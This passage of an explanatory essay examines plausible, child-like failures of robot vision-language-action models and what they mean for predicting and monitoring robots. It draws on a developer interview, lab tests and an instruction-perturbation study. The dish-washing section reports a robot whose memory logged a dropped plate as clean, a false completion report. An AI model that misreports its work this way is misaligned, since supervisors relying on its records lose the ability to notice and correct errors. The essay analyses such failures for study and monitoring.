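# Semantically sensible errors in robots: what plausible, child-like mistakes mean for prediction, monitoring and safety

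## How robots run by learned models go wrong

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Companies and university laboratories use VLAs to make robots fold laundry, clear tables and tidy kitchens, including kitchens not in the training data. These robots still fail regularly. Sometimes they appear to malfunction, as when the arm shakes or the gripper closes beside the cup. At other times the robot does something orderly that nobody asked for but that makes some sense to a person watching. It is unclear whether the plausibility of these errors makes them easier for a supervisor to anticipate or easier to miss.

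Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described one such error in a 2026 interview, The Peterman Pod's *Sergey Levine*. The company was testing its vision-language-action model (VLA) π0.5 in a kitchen, where the robot was told to put away the utensils. It pulled at a drawer but could not open it. It then moved to the oven next to the drawer, opened it and started putting the utensils inside.

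Levine compared the robot's "semantically sensible" mistakes with those of language models, which began to make sense once the models were good enough. Levine suggested that a child who has to tidy up might also put a spatula in the oven, since an oven is a container, things fit in it, and nobody sees them there. But Levine later said the robot should open the oven and take the spatula out, because "It knows that this is not the thing you do semantically." Levine considered using common sense to repair mistakes an important step that robotics has yet to take.

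The error does look sensible, but it is much less certain that general knowledge about containers produced it. The evidence is a single anecdote that a founder of the company recalled a year or so later, with no count of attempts and no record of what the model computed. In another story from The Peterman Pod, a laundry robot in late 2024 pulled two shirts out of a hamper at once, disentangled them, put one back and folded the other. Nobody watching expected it to cope, yet Levine added that some investigation afterwards could trace the behaviour to a piece of training data. The oven error may also have come from a particular piece of training data.

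### From an instruction to a movement

In robotics, a policy is the learned rule a robot uses to choose its next actions from what it perceives and what someone told it. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) built the policy in *π0.5* on a vision-language model, a network already trained on web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them. They then trained it further on robot data, so that the same network produces both text and movement.

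Suppose the instruction is "put away the dishes". The model receives images from four cameras (one facing forward, one backward and one on each wrist), along with the positions of the robot's joints, grippers and torso and the speed of its wheeled base. It first uses these and the instruction to output a subtask, a short phrase that names the next step, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses the subtask and the current images to output a one-second chunk of movement, made up of 50 successive sets of targets for the arms, grippers, torso and base. Simple controllers drive the motors towards those targets. The cycle repeats until the task ends, with movements updated more often than subtasks. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes the subtask as the model "telling itself" what to do next, which means that the network's text output becomes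 one of its inputs.

Black and colleagues write the whole thing as a product of two probabilities:

π(a, s | o, i) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, i)

Here o stands for the images and joint positions, i for the instruction, s for the subtask and a for the chunk of movement. The model uses π(s | o, i) to choose a subtask based on the instruction, then π(a | o, s) to choose a movement without using the instruction. If the subtask is "open the oven", the movement step does not receive the words "put away the utensils" and cannot detect a conflict between them. Nothing later in the system checks the movement either, because there is no separate trajectory planning or collision detection. The model also generates each chunk by refining random numbers in ten steps, so two attempts from the same starting picture may differ.

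No programmer wrote a rule that spoons belong in drawers. What the model has absorbed about the use of objects comes from several kinds of data:

- about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes, plus recordings from other robots in homes and laboratories;
- descriptions of the successive subtasks in those recordings, which people wrote by hand;
- web data, meaning captions, questions and answers about images, and the locations of objects, including household objects in indoor scenes;
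- sessions in which experts steered a robot by choosing its subtasks one after another, as demonstrations of sensible next steps.

Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training showed mobile robots doing housework. Much of the rest relates to what things are and where they go, and the subtask step did worse when Black and colleagues left out the web data.

The robot learns associations between scenes, instructions and the steps that usually follow. Drawers and ovens are similar in these terms, since both have a handle at the front and a space inside, and both sit below the worktop. The training also had a gap where the robot went wrong. For the second phase, Black and colleagues kept only robot recordings that ended in success and stayed under a length limit. This would have removed most long struggles with a jammed drawer, and with them any demonstration of what to do when the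 obvious container will not open. A stuck drawer was therefore probably out of distribution, meaning unlike the situations in the training data.

### Where the oven could have come in

One possibility is that the error arose in the subtask step. With the drawer shut and a spoon in the gripper, the model may have output a phrase such as "open the oven", which the movement step then carried out. This is the explanation that fits Levine's comparison with a child, because the model would have chosen another container based on meaning.

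The movement step could have produced the same scene. The subtask may have remained "open the drawer" while the arm went to the nearest handle it could pull open, which was the oven's. The cameras would then show an open cavity and a spoon in the gripper, and a subtask like "put the spoon in the drawer" would end with the spoon in the oven. This explanation doesn't require the model to have treated the oven as a substitute container. An intermediate possibility is that the model mistook the oven door for a drawer front and named it wrongly. It learned to mark the relevant objects in the image before naming a subtask, and an error in the marking would carry over into every later step.

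The developers' published accounts are compatible with all of these. Physical Intelligence acknowledged that π0.5 often makes mistakes in both its semantic deductions and its motor commands. Black and colleagues list unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that are physically hard to open among the persistent difficulties, and they also call the subtask step "easily distracted". The steps also divide the work less cleanly than the formula suggests. When Black and colleagues switched off the subtask step and fed the instruction directly to the movement step, the robot came second among the seven arrangements they compared, ahead of one in which a human expert picked the subtasks. So the movement step has some knowledge of household tasks, and an error that arises there could still be partly semantic.

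In Levine's account, the drawer would not open, so the robot went to the oven. This gives the order of events but doesn't establish that the failure caused the switch. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, lists π0.5 among the models that act only on the current observation. Such a model keeps no record of having tried the drawer. In the paper's tests with refrigerators whose doors gave no clue as to which side opened, a policy without memory got stuck on one strategy, while a policy with memory changed its approach after a failed attempt. These results suggest that the π0.5 robot would have kept pulling at the drawer. It may have switched because something visible changed, for instance if its base had shifted and the oven now filled more of the image, or because of the random element in its movements.

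A record of the run could settle much of this, since the subtasks are plain text. Black and colleagues print them beneath the video frames of several successful runs. If the word "oven" appeared in the subtask, the subtask step chose the oven. If the word was "drawer", the robot either moved incorrectly or misidentified the object. Levine did not report the text, and the interview does not establish which step chose the oven.

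Newer models have the same ambiguity in a different form. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subtask step but gives the movement step the original instruction as well as the subtask. It also adds a short visual memory and, for some runs, artificial pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The memory should help with a stuck drawer. The pictures add another way for the same error to happen, because a picture of a spoon in an oven would steer the arm there as surely as a phrase would.

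### Names for the ways of failing

A test score would be little help in identifying any of these errors. In one task that Black and colleagues used, the robot earns a point each for picking up an item, opening the drawer, putting the item in and closing the drawer. A robot that picks up a spoon and places it in the oven scores one out of four, the same as a robot that picks up the spoon and waves it about until time runs out. Distinguishing the two requires terms for what happened during the rollout (one complete attempt by a policy at a task). The table gives these terms, with an example of each for the request "put the spoon in the drawer". Slip, lapse and mistake come from research on human error.

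| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent failure | A failed rollout whose movements work towards a recognisable outcome, though not the one requested | The robot leaves the spoon where it is and neatly folds a tea towel |
| Semantically sensible error | A coherent failure whose outcome is related in meaning to the request | The robot puts the spoon in the cupboard with the plates |
| Erratic failure | A failure in which successive actions are inconsistent with one another | The gripper heads for the spoon, veers towards the tap, turns back and shakes |
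| Substitution | The robot replaces the requested object, place or action with another one | A fork goes into the drawer in place of the spoon |
| Slip | The plan is right and the execution goes wrong | The subtask is "pick up the spoon", and the gripper closes on the whisk beside it |
| Lapse | The robot omits a step | The spoon goes in, and the drawer stays open |
| Mistake | The plan is wrong, and the robot carries it out as planned | The subtask is "put the spoon in the bin", and the arm does exactly that |
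| Retrieval-like behaviour | The rollout matches a task from the training demonstrations instead of the task requested | In every demonstration in a similar kitchen spoons went to the sink, and this one goes there too |
| False completion report | The robot's record or statement has a step as done when it is not | The log lists the spoon as put away while it lies on the floor |

Several of these terms can apply to one event, because they describe different aspects of it. The oven case is a coherent failure, a semantically sensible error and a substitution of one place for another. It was also a mistake if the predicted subtask was "open the oven", or a slip if it was "open the drawer", but the text of the subtask is missing. These words need some care when applied to a machine, because a person's plan involves an intention and the nearest thing to a plan in π0.5 is the predicted subtask.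 A false completion report, such as the one Levine mentioned about a plate that had fallen on the floor, is an error in what the robot records and can accompany any of the others.

A robot can behave coherently without behaving sensibly, and this happens more easily than the oven story suggests. Ai and colleagues describe how it can happen. If the robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model that learns from such data will often ignore the instruction and copy the usual behaviour. For example, if every demonstration in a kitchen consisted of folding the tea towel by the sink, a robot asked to put a spoon in the drawer might go to the sink, fold the towel in half twice and lay it flat. Every movement would serve a recognisable outcome, but that outcome would have nothing to do with the request.

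The same habit can also produce errors that look sensible by luck. Ai and colleagues built a test that asked for food to be moved from the microwave to the refrigerator, when the training data had only shown the opposite. A robot that fell back on the usual direction would still handle the right kind of object in the right two places, and an observer might conclude that it had misheard the instruction. The error would have the same cause as the folded towel, so how sensible an error looks is weak evidence of what caused it.

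Other failures are hard to classify as either coherent or erratic. Black and colleagues report a robot that got distracted while putting things away and closed and opened a drawer several times. Each pull and push is orderly, but the subtasks contradict each other, so the behaviour is coherent over two seconds and erratic over a minute. A robot that tugs steadily at a jammed drawer is not erratic, but "coherent failure" does not fit either, because the robot is working towards exactly what someone requested.

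Researchers who build tests and monitoring software classify failures differently, so their figures are hard to apply to other classifications. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) separates erratic failures from failures of task progression, in which a policy consistently takes actions that do not solve the task. The errors at the jammed drawer, the tea towel and the oven would all count as failures of task progression. To prepare training data for π0.7, human annotators marked parts of recordings as mistakes, and Ai and colleagues give both a missed grasp and a wrong subtask as examples of that single label.

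*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports 320 attempts by π0.5 and three other policies on an inexpensive tabletop arm. Yu and Qiu gave every failure one main cause: an unstable grasp, a repetition loop, a misalignment, or a "state mismatch", in which the policy continues as if something false were true. Their scheme counts only the state mismatch as semantic, and their example is an arm that goes on to transport an object it failed to grasp. Moving an empty gripper to a box is a different error from putting a spoon in an oven, but the scheme would probably classify both as state mismatches. Unstable execution was the dominant source of failure. The arm has play in its joints and limited precision, which must increase the share of physical failures. Still, most failures on that hardware did not resemble the oven case, which is a reason not to treat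 that anecdote as typical.

### Easier to foresee, or easier to overlook

People can draw opposite conclusions about safety from the oven error. The hopeful view is that sensible errors are easier to foresee. Someone preparing a kitchen for a robot can list the other places a spoon might plausibly go: the sink, the dishwasher, the bin, the wrong drawer, the oven. They can then lock or disconnect the oven. They couldn't make such a short list for an arm that jerks about at random, because it may hit anything within reach. Levine's remark about taking the spatula out again also supports the hopeful view, since a model whose errors stay close to the meaning of the request may also be able to correct them. However, people may be able to explain an error afterwards that they would not have guarded against. Levine told the story in reply to a question about astonishing capabilities, and gave no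 sign that anyone had predicted the robot would use the oven.

One worry is that sensible errors are easier to overlook than obvious ones like a shaking arm. A robot that puts utensils in the oven and closes the door looks like it is doing its job, and it leaves the counter clear. The error may come to light only when someone turns the oven on with a plastic spatula inside. In Levine's comparison with the child, too, nobody sees what is in the oven. Whether the error is caught in time depends largely on whether anyone is watching, and on whether that person checks where things ended up or only whether the counter is tidy.

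Asked about the risks of more capable robots, Levine told The Peterman Pod that the company's philosophy is to put systems into the world and "keep your eyes open, see what happens, and adjust as you go." How well this works depends partly on whether people can foresee or notice sensible errors. If these errors are easy to foresee, much of the adjusting can happen before a robot enters a home, but if they are easy to overlook, people may miss something like a misplaced spatula even when they are watching for mistakes.

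## Failures reported by developers and testers

Levine told The Peterman Pod about a dish-washing test at Physical Intelligence in which a robot had to pick up plates, wash them with a sponge and put them on a drying rack, while keeping a text "scratch pad" of the ones it had finished. The robot dropped a grey plate on the floor, moved its base so that the plate was out of sight, and recorded it as clean. A written record like this could reduce how much people need to watch a robot, provided the record is accurate.

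Levine compared both this and the oven error to the behaviour of a child. The way such a memory works suggests a more mundane explanation than the one the comparison brings to mind, that the robot was hiding the evidence.

### How a dropped plate becomes a clean one

The robot was probably running MEM, the memory system that Torne and colleagues published in March 2026, though Levine did not name it. MEM extends the subtask step of the earlier models. Besides choosing the next subtask, that step now rewrites a short summary of what has happened so far. In the notation used above for π0.5, it computes

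π(s, m′ | o, m, i)

where m is the old summary and m′ the new one. The summary is therefore a prediction, produced in the same way as the subtask, and no separate sensor or program confirms it.

To create training examples, Torne and colleagues gave a language model the list of subtasks in each recording, labelled by whether each had succeeded, and asked it to summarise whatever still mattered. A robot at work has no such labels, so it has to infer success from its cameras and from the text it wrote a moment earlier. With the plate out of view, the robot has no image against which to check the sentence "I cleaned the grey plate". Most of the training recordings are also near-perfect demonstrations, in which an instruction to wash a plate almost always leads to a washed plate, so the robot may have written the most likely next line. Every later summary builds on that line, so the error can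 last for the rest of the task.

The design also leaves out failures on purpose. If the robot tries three times to pick up a bowl, the summary should stay the same until the bowl is in the gripper. Torne and colleagues found that this worked much better than listing every past subtask, because long runs of repeated subtasks are rare in demonstrations and make the model perform worse. But even a correct summary may therefore omit a dropped plate, so it would be misleading as an incident log.

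The published scores do not measure how often this happens. In the kitchen-cleaning test, the robot earned a point for each completed subtask, with about eight subtasks per attempt and ten attempts per policy. It loses points for a plate on the floor whether or not its memory records the plate as clean. In announcing the system, Physical Intelligence argued that a robot that discards its history ends up with "nonsensical behavior" on long tasks. The plate case suggests that memory can prevent some of this behavior and still leave errors that are more plausible and harder to spot.

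### Sensible movements and unfinished tasks

People outside the company have seen sensible errors too. GRASP Lab's *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025) describes more than 300 attempts at tasks by a version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, controlling a robot arm at the University of Pennsylvania. The arm had one camera to its side and another on its wrist. The testers worked in a kitchen, where they improvised tasks, moved the cameras and objects, and looked for cases that might make the model fail.

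They found that π0 usually did something sensible but often didn't finish the task. Average progress was 42.3%. The table gives the figures for four types of task. Its last column can be calculated from the other two if a success counts as 100% progress.

| Type of task | Average progress | Success rate | Average progress in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing objects | 38.4% | 24% | 19% |
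| Pouring | 52.3% | 24% | 37% |
| Folding cloth and paper | 47.0% | 19.4% | 34% |
| Drawers, doors and lids | 37.8% | 28.5% | 13% |

Failed attempts at drawers, doors and lids got about an eighth of the way through the task on average. In many of them, the robot can't have done much more than make a sensible-looking reach for the right handle.

Some failures resembled the oven error. When the testers asked for water to be poured into a pot, the robot tended to pick up the pot instead of the water bottle, and succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Other failures were coherent but not sensible. When the instruction was a string of random letters, the robot picked up marker pens, an orderly action with a recognisable outcome but no relation to any request. Pens make up about a sixth of the objects in DROID, the open collection of robot recordings that the developers used to adapt this version of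 π0 to the arm. The robot also tended to fold newspapers from left to right. It made fair progress when told just to fold a newspaper, but none when told to fold it from right to left.

Small changes of wording had large effects. When told to "close the toilet", meaning a toy toilet, the robot wandered about and failed every time. "Close the white lid of the toilet" always worked. In one set of tests the robot never managed to place a can "into the tray", but it succeeded in 58.3% of attempts when the wording was "into the red tray". Elsewhere the testers report a 30% success rate for the shorter wording, which is still much lower. Most people would treat each pair as the same request, so someone who had watched the robot reliably close the lid would have no reason to expect it to fail under the shorter wording.

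The evidence on camera angle is weaker. GRASP Lab reports that success on the same task could change dramatically with the viewpoint, but gives no rates. It also reports that the robot tolerated movements of the side camera during a task. To test blocked cameras, GRASP Lab had the robot try to put a pink object in a bowl four times in each condition. All four attempts succeeded with both views clear, and two succeeded when the side camera was blocked part-way through. With the wrist camera blocked, the robot froze and no attempts succeeded.

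The robot also sometimes froze with nothing in the way, such as when its gripper was already on a drawer handle. An onlooker could mistake this for hesitation. According to GRASP Lab, nothing is moving in most training images of a gripper on a handle, so staying still becomes the most likely next action. At other times the robot froze because the model produced a block of numbers of the wrong size, and the software substituted "no motion" until the next usable output.

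### Jitter, an open door and a box

A master's student in engineering at the University of Toronto saw much less orderly behaviour. The student and a research lead spent six weeks training a VLA for Stanford's BEHAVIOR-1K Challenge, a contest in which robots do household chores in simulation, and scored 1.78%. In *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, the student writes that the robot at first hardly moved, jittering on the spot with an occasional violent jerk, even though the model predicted the movements in held-out recordings well. The model had learned to continue whatever motion the joints were already making, so it could predict the movements of an arm in motion but couldn't start one from rest. The team fixed this by hiding the joint positions for much of the training, so the model had to rely on the cameras.

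Other failures depended on how often the robot replanned. The team first used temporal ensembling, in which the model produces a new plan at every time step. Each plan covers many steps, so the plans overlap, and the robot carries out the average of their actions for the current step. The team then tried receding horizon control, in which the robot carries out a full plan of 50 actions over about two seconds, without looking at new images, before planning again. On navigation tasks, temporal ensembling succeeded about 30% of the time and receding horizon control succeeded 100% of the time.

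The student's explanation is that a model with no memory keeps reversing its decisions. Halfway through a doorway, the robot would act as though the door were still closed, try to open it again and collide with it. A robot that has committed to 50 actions gets through the doorway before it can change its decision.

This is plausible, but the comparison changed two things at once. Under receding horizon control, the model plans less often, so it has fewer chances to contradict itself, though it still has no memory. The method also removes the averaging, which can itself do harm, because the average of a plan to walk on and a plan to reach for the handle does neither. The student gives no number of attempts and did not test the two changes separately. Even so, the result suggests that how erratic a robot looks depends partly on a setting outside the trained network. Physical Intelligence uses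 an intermediate setting for π0.7, which plans 50 steps ahead and carries out 15 or 25 of them before planning again. Those 15 or 25 steps take a third to half a second on most of the company's robots.

In another failure, the robot carried a box to the garage and left again without putting it down. This error is closer to a lapse, since each leg of the trip was orderly and the robot omitted one step, although the student presents it as more evidence of incoherence. Anyone who saw only part of the trip would have thought the task was going well.

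Predicting an error and detecting it are separate problems. The student treats them as one in concluding that such robots are hard to monitor because a monitor has to predict what the robot will do next. Nobody could have predicted the collision in the doorway, but anyone watching would have noticed it. A supervisor who relied on the robot's notes would have missed the unwashed plate, even though that error is easy to explain afterwards.

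### The air fryer

A test of π0.7 gives a better idea of which step failed. Physical Intelligence told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, it completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used instructions from several coached attempts to train the model's subtask step, after which the robot could do the task without anyone speaking to it.

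None of this involved new recordings of arm movements. The robot could already carry out most of the steps once someone named them, so its main difficulty was probably choosing them. The same method could have helped locate the cause of the oven error. If a person had chosen the subtasks at the jammed drawer and the arm had still gone to the oven, the fault would have been in the movement step.

It is less clear how new the task was. Ai and colleagues had not deliberately collected any recordings of it. After a lot of searching, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and some footage in DROID. They considered these quite different from the test and took the robot's performance as a sign that it could recombine skills. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* (2026) pointed out that the arm in the DROID footage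 opens an air fryer's drawer and places a bottle inside, which is very close to the sweet potato task.

The same doubt applies to the laundry robot that put back one of two tangled shirts, since Levine thought the behaviour came from the training data. The Toronto student's robot backed up and tried again after a missed grasp. The student states that no demonstration contained such retries, though this is hard to check with thousands of recordings.

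This matters for predicting failures as well as for explaining successes. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a different robot. But they acknowledge that, with so much varied data, it is hard in practice to be certain which tasks are new, so a developer may not know which success rate to expect. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test version of its service that lets other organisations run its latest models on their own robots. These customers will find it even harder to predict success rates, because they will know far less than the company about the training data.

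### What anecdotes leave out

These reports show that sensible errors happen in more than one model and that people outside the company see them too, but they are not enough to estimate how common the errors are. One reason is that the people reporting them chose which cases to describe. Levine was answering a question about astonishing capabilities, and a routine failure, such as a gripper repeatedly closing beside a plate, would not have answered it. The Toronto student was arguing that current VLAs have structural weaknesses, and selected failures that illustrate them. GRASP Lab describes its successful clips as cherry-picked and its whole method as a "vibe check", a term for informal testing borrowed from work on chatbots.

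This selection makes it hard to assess Levine's suggestion that errors become more sensible as models improve. The reports appear to fit it. The weakest robot jittered, π0 mixed sensible starts with freezing and wandering, and the memorable errors of the later models look like a child's. But the robots also differed in their bodies, tasks and training data, one existed only in simulation, and the people describing them had different reasons for doing so. Any of these differences could produce the same apparent trend.

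Levine also did not give the number of attempts or a count of errors under a fixed definition, so the error rate is unknown. The oven error could have occurred once in twenty attempts or once in twenty thousand. Levine made a similar point about success in the interview, calling generalisation "a property of many trials, not of one trial". GRASP Lab gives a number of attempts, but it scored them by progress and did not count the sensible failures. It comes closest to such a count in its tests with packaged groceries, such as a mustard bottle and a can of spam, where in most attempts the robot tried to grasp the item but did not get a firm hold. Yu and Qiu likewise found that unstable execution was the main source of failure on their tabletop arm. Both results suggest that errors like the oven case are a minority of failures, at least for cheaper hardware and older models.

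People who report these failures tend to describe the robot's movements as if it had beliefs and aims. Levine described the dish-washing robot's behavior in the first person, as if the robot were speaking. The Toronto student wrote that the robot with the box had forgotten why it was in the garage, although the model had no memory that could hold a reason. GRASP Lab warns against this habit, noting that π0's routine of reaching, grasping, moving, releasing and returning to its starting position may reflect the training data and not an understanding of the task. But in the same write-up, the lab describes a robot that "seems to think the gripper is high enough" while it pushes a bottle into the side of a bowl.

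An error seems more sensible once a narrator has supplied a reason for it, and this habit affects the evidence. Without the narration, the dish-washing case consists of a plate on the floor, a robot that has moved, and a false line of text. The same evidence would result if the robot were concealing its mistake or if a model had written the most likely next sentence. Developers could get better evidence from records they can already produce, by comparing the robot's written subtasks and memory with the video of every attempt, including uneventful ones, and counting how often the text lists a step as done when the video shows otherwise.

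## Experiments that change the instruction or the scene

Developers' stories describe what a robot did but seldom show why. An experimenter can learn more about the cause by changing one thing, such as the instruction or the position of an object, and running the same policy again. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly in simulation, and counted the outcomes. Most of the errors were coherent, but the robots were usually carrying out a task from their training, and nobody scored whether that task made sense as a response to the request.

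### Two kinds of change

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested two VLAs, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Both models had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on demonstrations of these tasks. LIBERO has four groups of ten tasks. The Spatial tasks differ in where objects are, the Object tasks in which object to pick up, and the Goal tasks in what to do within one shared scene. The Long tasks have several steps.

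Chen and colleagues sorted their changes by whether the original movement would still succeed. Nuisance changes, such as rewording the instruction or altering an object's appearance, leave the right action the same. Counterfactual changes, such as swapping two objects or naming a different target in the instruction, require a new action. The table gives average success rates over the four groups.

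| Change | Does the old movement still work? | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | Yes | 96% | 92% |
| New appearance of an object | Usually | 87% | 77% |
| Two positions swapped | No | 27% | 1% |
| New task in the instruction | No | 26% | 20% |

Someone who saw either robot handle new wording would have had good reason to trust it, but no warning of what would happen when two objects swapped places.

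Chen and colleagues took their changes to the instruction and scene from a benchmark called LIBERO-PRO, but first they had to fix its published software, which took the instruction from a file name. In the tests with reworded or new instructions, the policy therefore received the old instruction while the simulator scored the new task. A policy that followed the instruction it received would have failed the new task, so older results from this benchmark may understate how well robots follow language. To check the repaired version, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that used the instruction and the positions of all the objects. It completed 90 of 100 new-instruction tasks in the Object group, compared with 11% for π0.5.

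### What the robots did instead

Chen and colleagues ran π0.5 through 381 rollouts with deliberate changes to see what the robot did when it didn't take the right action. An annotator compared each rollout with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the demonstrations, then chose one of seven labels. In 264 rollouts (69%), the behaviour was retrieval-like: 200 followed the original task, 59 followed a different known task, and five combined parts of several. The robot carried out the changed task at least approximately in 101 rollouts (27%) and showed no coherent movement in the other 16 (4%).

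Every rollout began with a deliberate change, so these figures do not describe failures in ordinary use. They also include two changes after which the familiar behaviour could still be right, moving the target by 10 cm and rewording the description of where an object was. Excluding those two raises the retrieval-like share to 87% of 291 rollouts.

A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the rollouts. The two annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). On the seven detailed labels they agreed 74% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. For retrieval-like rollouts on the Goal tasks, a program that found the demonstration nearest to each path matched the human label in 87 of 99 cases. The judgement of whether a rollout was retrieval-like is therefore fairly dependable,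 but the detailed labels are less so.

GR00T-N1.7 produced similar results on the same 381 changes. Its behaviour was retrieval-like in 73% of rollouts, followed the change in 14% and was incoherent in 13%. The two models use different components to generate movements, so the pattern is not specific to π0.5.

The totals hide large differences between kinds of change, as these results for π0.5 show.

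| Group and change | Rollouts | Original task | Another known task | Changed task | No coherent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal: new verb | 33 | 27 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Goal: new object | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Goal: several changes at once | 30 | 7 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| Spatial: new destination | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object: two positions swapped | 30 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Object: target moved 10 cm | 30 | 0 | 4 | 25 | 1 |

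When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial tasks, the robot took the object to the original one every time. When several words changed at once in the Goal tasks, it usually carried out another task it knew. A robot that ignored language would mostly have kept doing the original task.

The last two rows separate choosing an object from reaching for it. In nine further rollouts, Chen and colleagues swapped the requested object with another and then moved that other object by 10 cm. All nine times the arm went for the wrong object and followed it accurately to its new position, in a reach that would have looked smooth and well aimed to an onlooker.

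None of the seven labels covers whether the wrong outcome was related in meaning to the request, so the study measures coherence, not sensibleness. In one case, π0.5 was told to put a plate on the cabinet but carried on with the original task, which was to put a bowl there. The error looks like a sensible substitution because a bowl is a lot like a plate. With a few kitchen objects on one table, almost any wrong task will seem related to the right one.

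### Finding the object or looking up the task

Chen and colleagues explain the pattern by contrasting two idealised policies. As before, o stands for the images and joint positions, i for the instruction and a for the movement. The first policy finds the named object in the scene:

π(a | o, i) = π(a | g(o, r(i)))

Here r(i) is whatever the instruction refers to, such as the plate, and g locates it in the current images. If the plate moves, or the instruction names something else, the movement changes too. The second policy looks up the nearest known instruction:

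π(a | o, i) = π(a | k(i)), where k(i) = argminⱼ d(f(i), f(iⱼ))

The function f turns an instruction into the model's internal representation, d measures the distance between two such representations, and k(i) identifies the closest training instruction. The policy then performs the movement paired with that instruction.

Both policies handle a reworded instruction, because the nearest known instruction stays the same and the old movement still works. If two objects swap places, the lookup policy still finds the same known instruction and reaches for the wrong object. If the instruction itself changes, the lookup may return the original task or a different known one, and these were the two most common errors in the labelled rollouts. With the real models, the arm followed objects that had moved, so they are not pure lookup tables. Chen and colleagues think the instruction selects a familiar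 task and vision adjusts how the arm carries it out. They call this instruction-action binding.

The training data may give no grounds for preferring one policy to the other. In LIBERO, the demonstrations of a given task all follow much the same path, so both policies predict them about equally well. The mathematics of training makes this more exact. Both models learn by flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random numbers a₀ into a demonstrated movement a. Part of the way along, at aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta, the best prediction of the direction to take is an average over the demonstrations:

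v* = E[a − a₀ | aₜ, t, o, i]

If the nearest known instruction almost determines the demonstrated movement, replacing o and i with k(i) barely changes this average. A network that doesn't use the plate's position can then reach nearly the same training error as one that does.

On this account, more data of the same kind would not help. Chen and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 on a quarter, a half and all of the original demonstrations. In every group, success after a counterfactual change stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on unchanged tasks. On Object tasks with swapped positions, success fell from 40% with a quarter of the data to 24% with all of it.

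### Reading and replacing the internal state

If the lookup account is right, it should be possible to tell from the model's internal state which familiar task is coming. Chen and colleagues took 45 rollouts in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to carry out a different known task. They recorded the state that the movement-generating part of the network takes as input, then computed the same state for each of the ten known instructions with the picture unchanged. The task the robot carried out was the closest match in 34 of the 45 cases and among the closest three in 43. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 cases.

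This is encouraging for monitoring, because software with access to the network could often identify which wrong task was under way when the wording alone would not reveal it. But the robot had switched tasks in all 45 cases, so the result does not show whether the same reading could warn of a switch in advance or how many false alarms it would raise.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the state causes the behaviour, which a match does not prove. While the robot worked on one Object task, they repeatedly overwrote the state with one computed from another task's instruction and opening image. They tested 50 pairs of tasks, four times each. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, and in none of 200 controls that kept the original task's state. With GR00T-N1.7, the figures were 121 and none.

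The state clearly influences where the arm goes. But the replacement also included a frozen picture of a different scene, so this experiment does not show how much of the effect came from the instruction. The frozen picture may also explain why neither robot ever completed the other task. A smaller test kept the picture fixed and swapped only the instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the substituted task, with an average alignment of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks. The instruction therefore has an effect of its own, at least on a single predicted movement.

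### Retraining on rearranged scenes

If the fault lies in the data, the remedy is to add demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements. Chen and colleagues made these by mirroring or shifting the simulated scenes, replaying the movements with matching adjustments, and keeping the attempts that succeeded. They also trained the model on each original and its rearranged counterpart together, so that both influenced the same update. They call the method Equivariant Counterfactual Training.

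With other conditions held equal, average success rose from 36% to 59% with swapped positions and from 21% to 28% with new instructions. Most of the improvement with swapped positions came from the extra data, and a few points from the pairing. On the 381 labelled changes, the retrained π0.5 followed the change in 48% of rollouts, up from 27%, and the share of retrieval-like rollouts fell from 69% to 47%. The π0.5 comparison is less controlled because the two networks also differed in which parts fine-tuning had adjusted.

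The improvement was selective in a way that supports the explanation. When the instruction named a new destination in the Spatial tasks, the original model still completed the old placement in 29 of 30 rollouts, while the retrained model did so in three. When the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the black bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names that bowl, so no example required the model to attend to the object's name.

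The extra scenes must also look different from the original ones. In an early attempt, Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Chen and colleagues then tested the same idea on a real UR5e arm, with the instruction "pick up the [object] and put it in the box" and four objects. Every version of the policy learned from 400 demonstrations. One version was trained on a single arrangement, and the others on four arrangements with 100 demonstrations each. When the objects and the box were in positions not used in any training arrangement, the single-arrangement version succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. Training on four arrangements raised this to 30 of 40, and pairing them raised it to 35. In the original arrangement, successes fell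 only slightly, from 40 of 40 to 37.

This is evidence that people deploying robots can prevent many of these errors by varying the demonstrations, without collecting more of them. It does not show that the 69% figure holds for real robots, because all the labelled rollouts came from simulation.

### Language ignored or language misused

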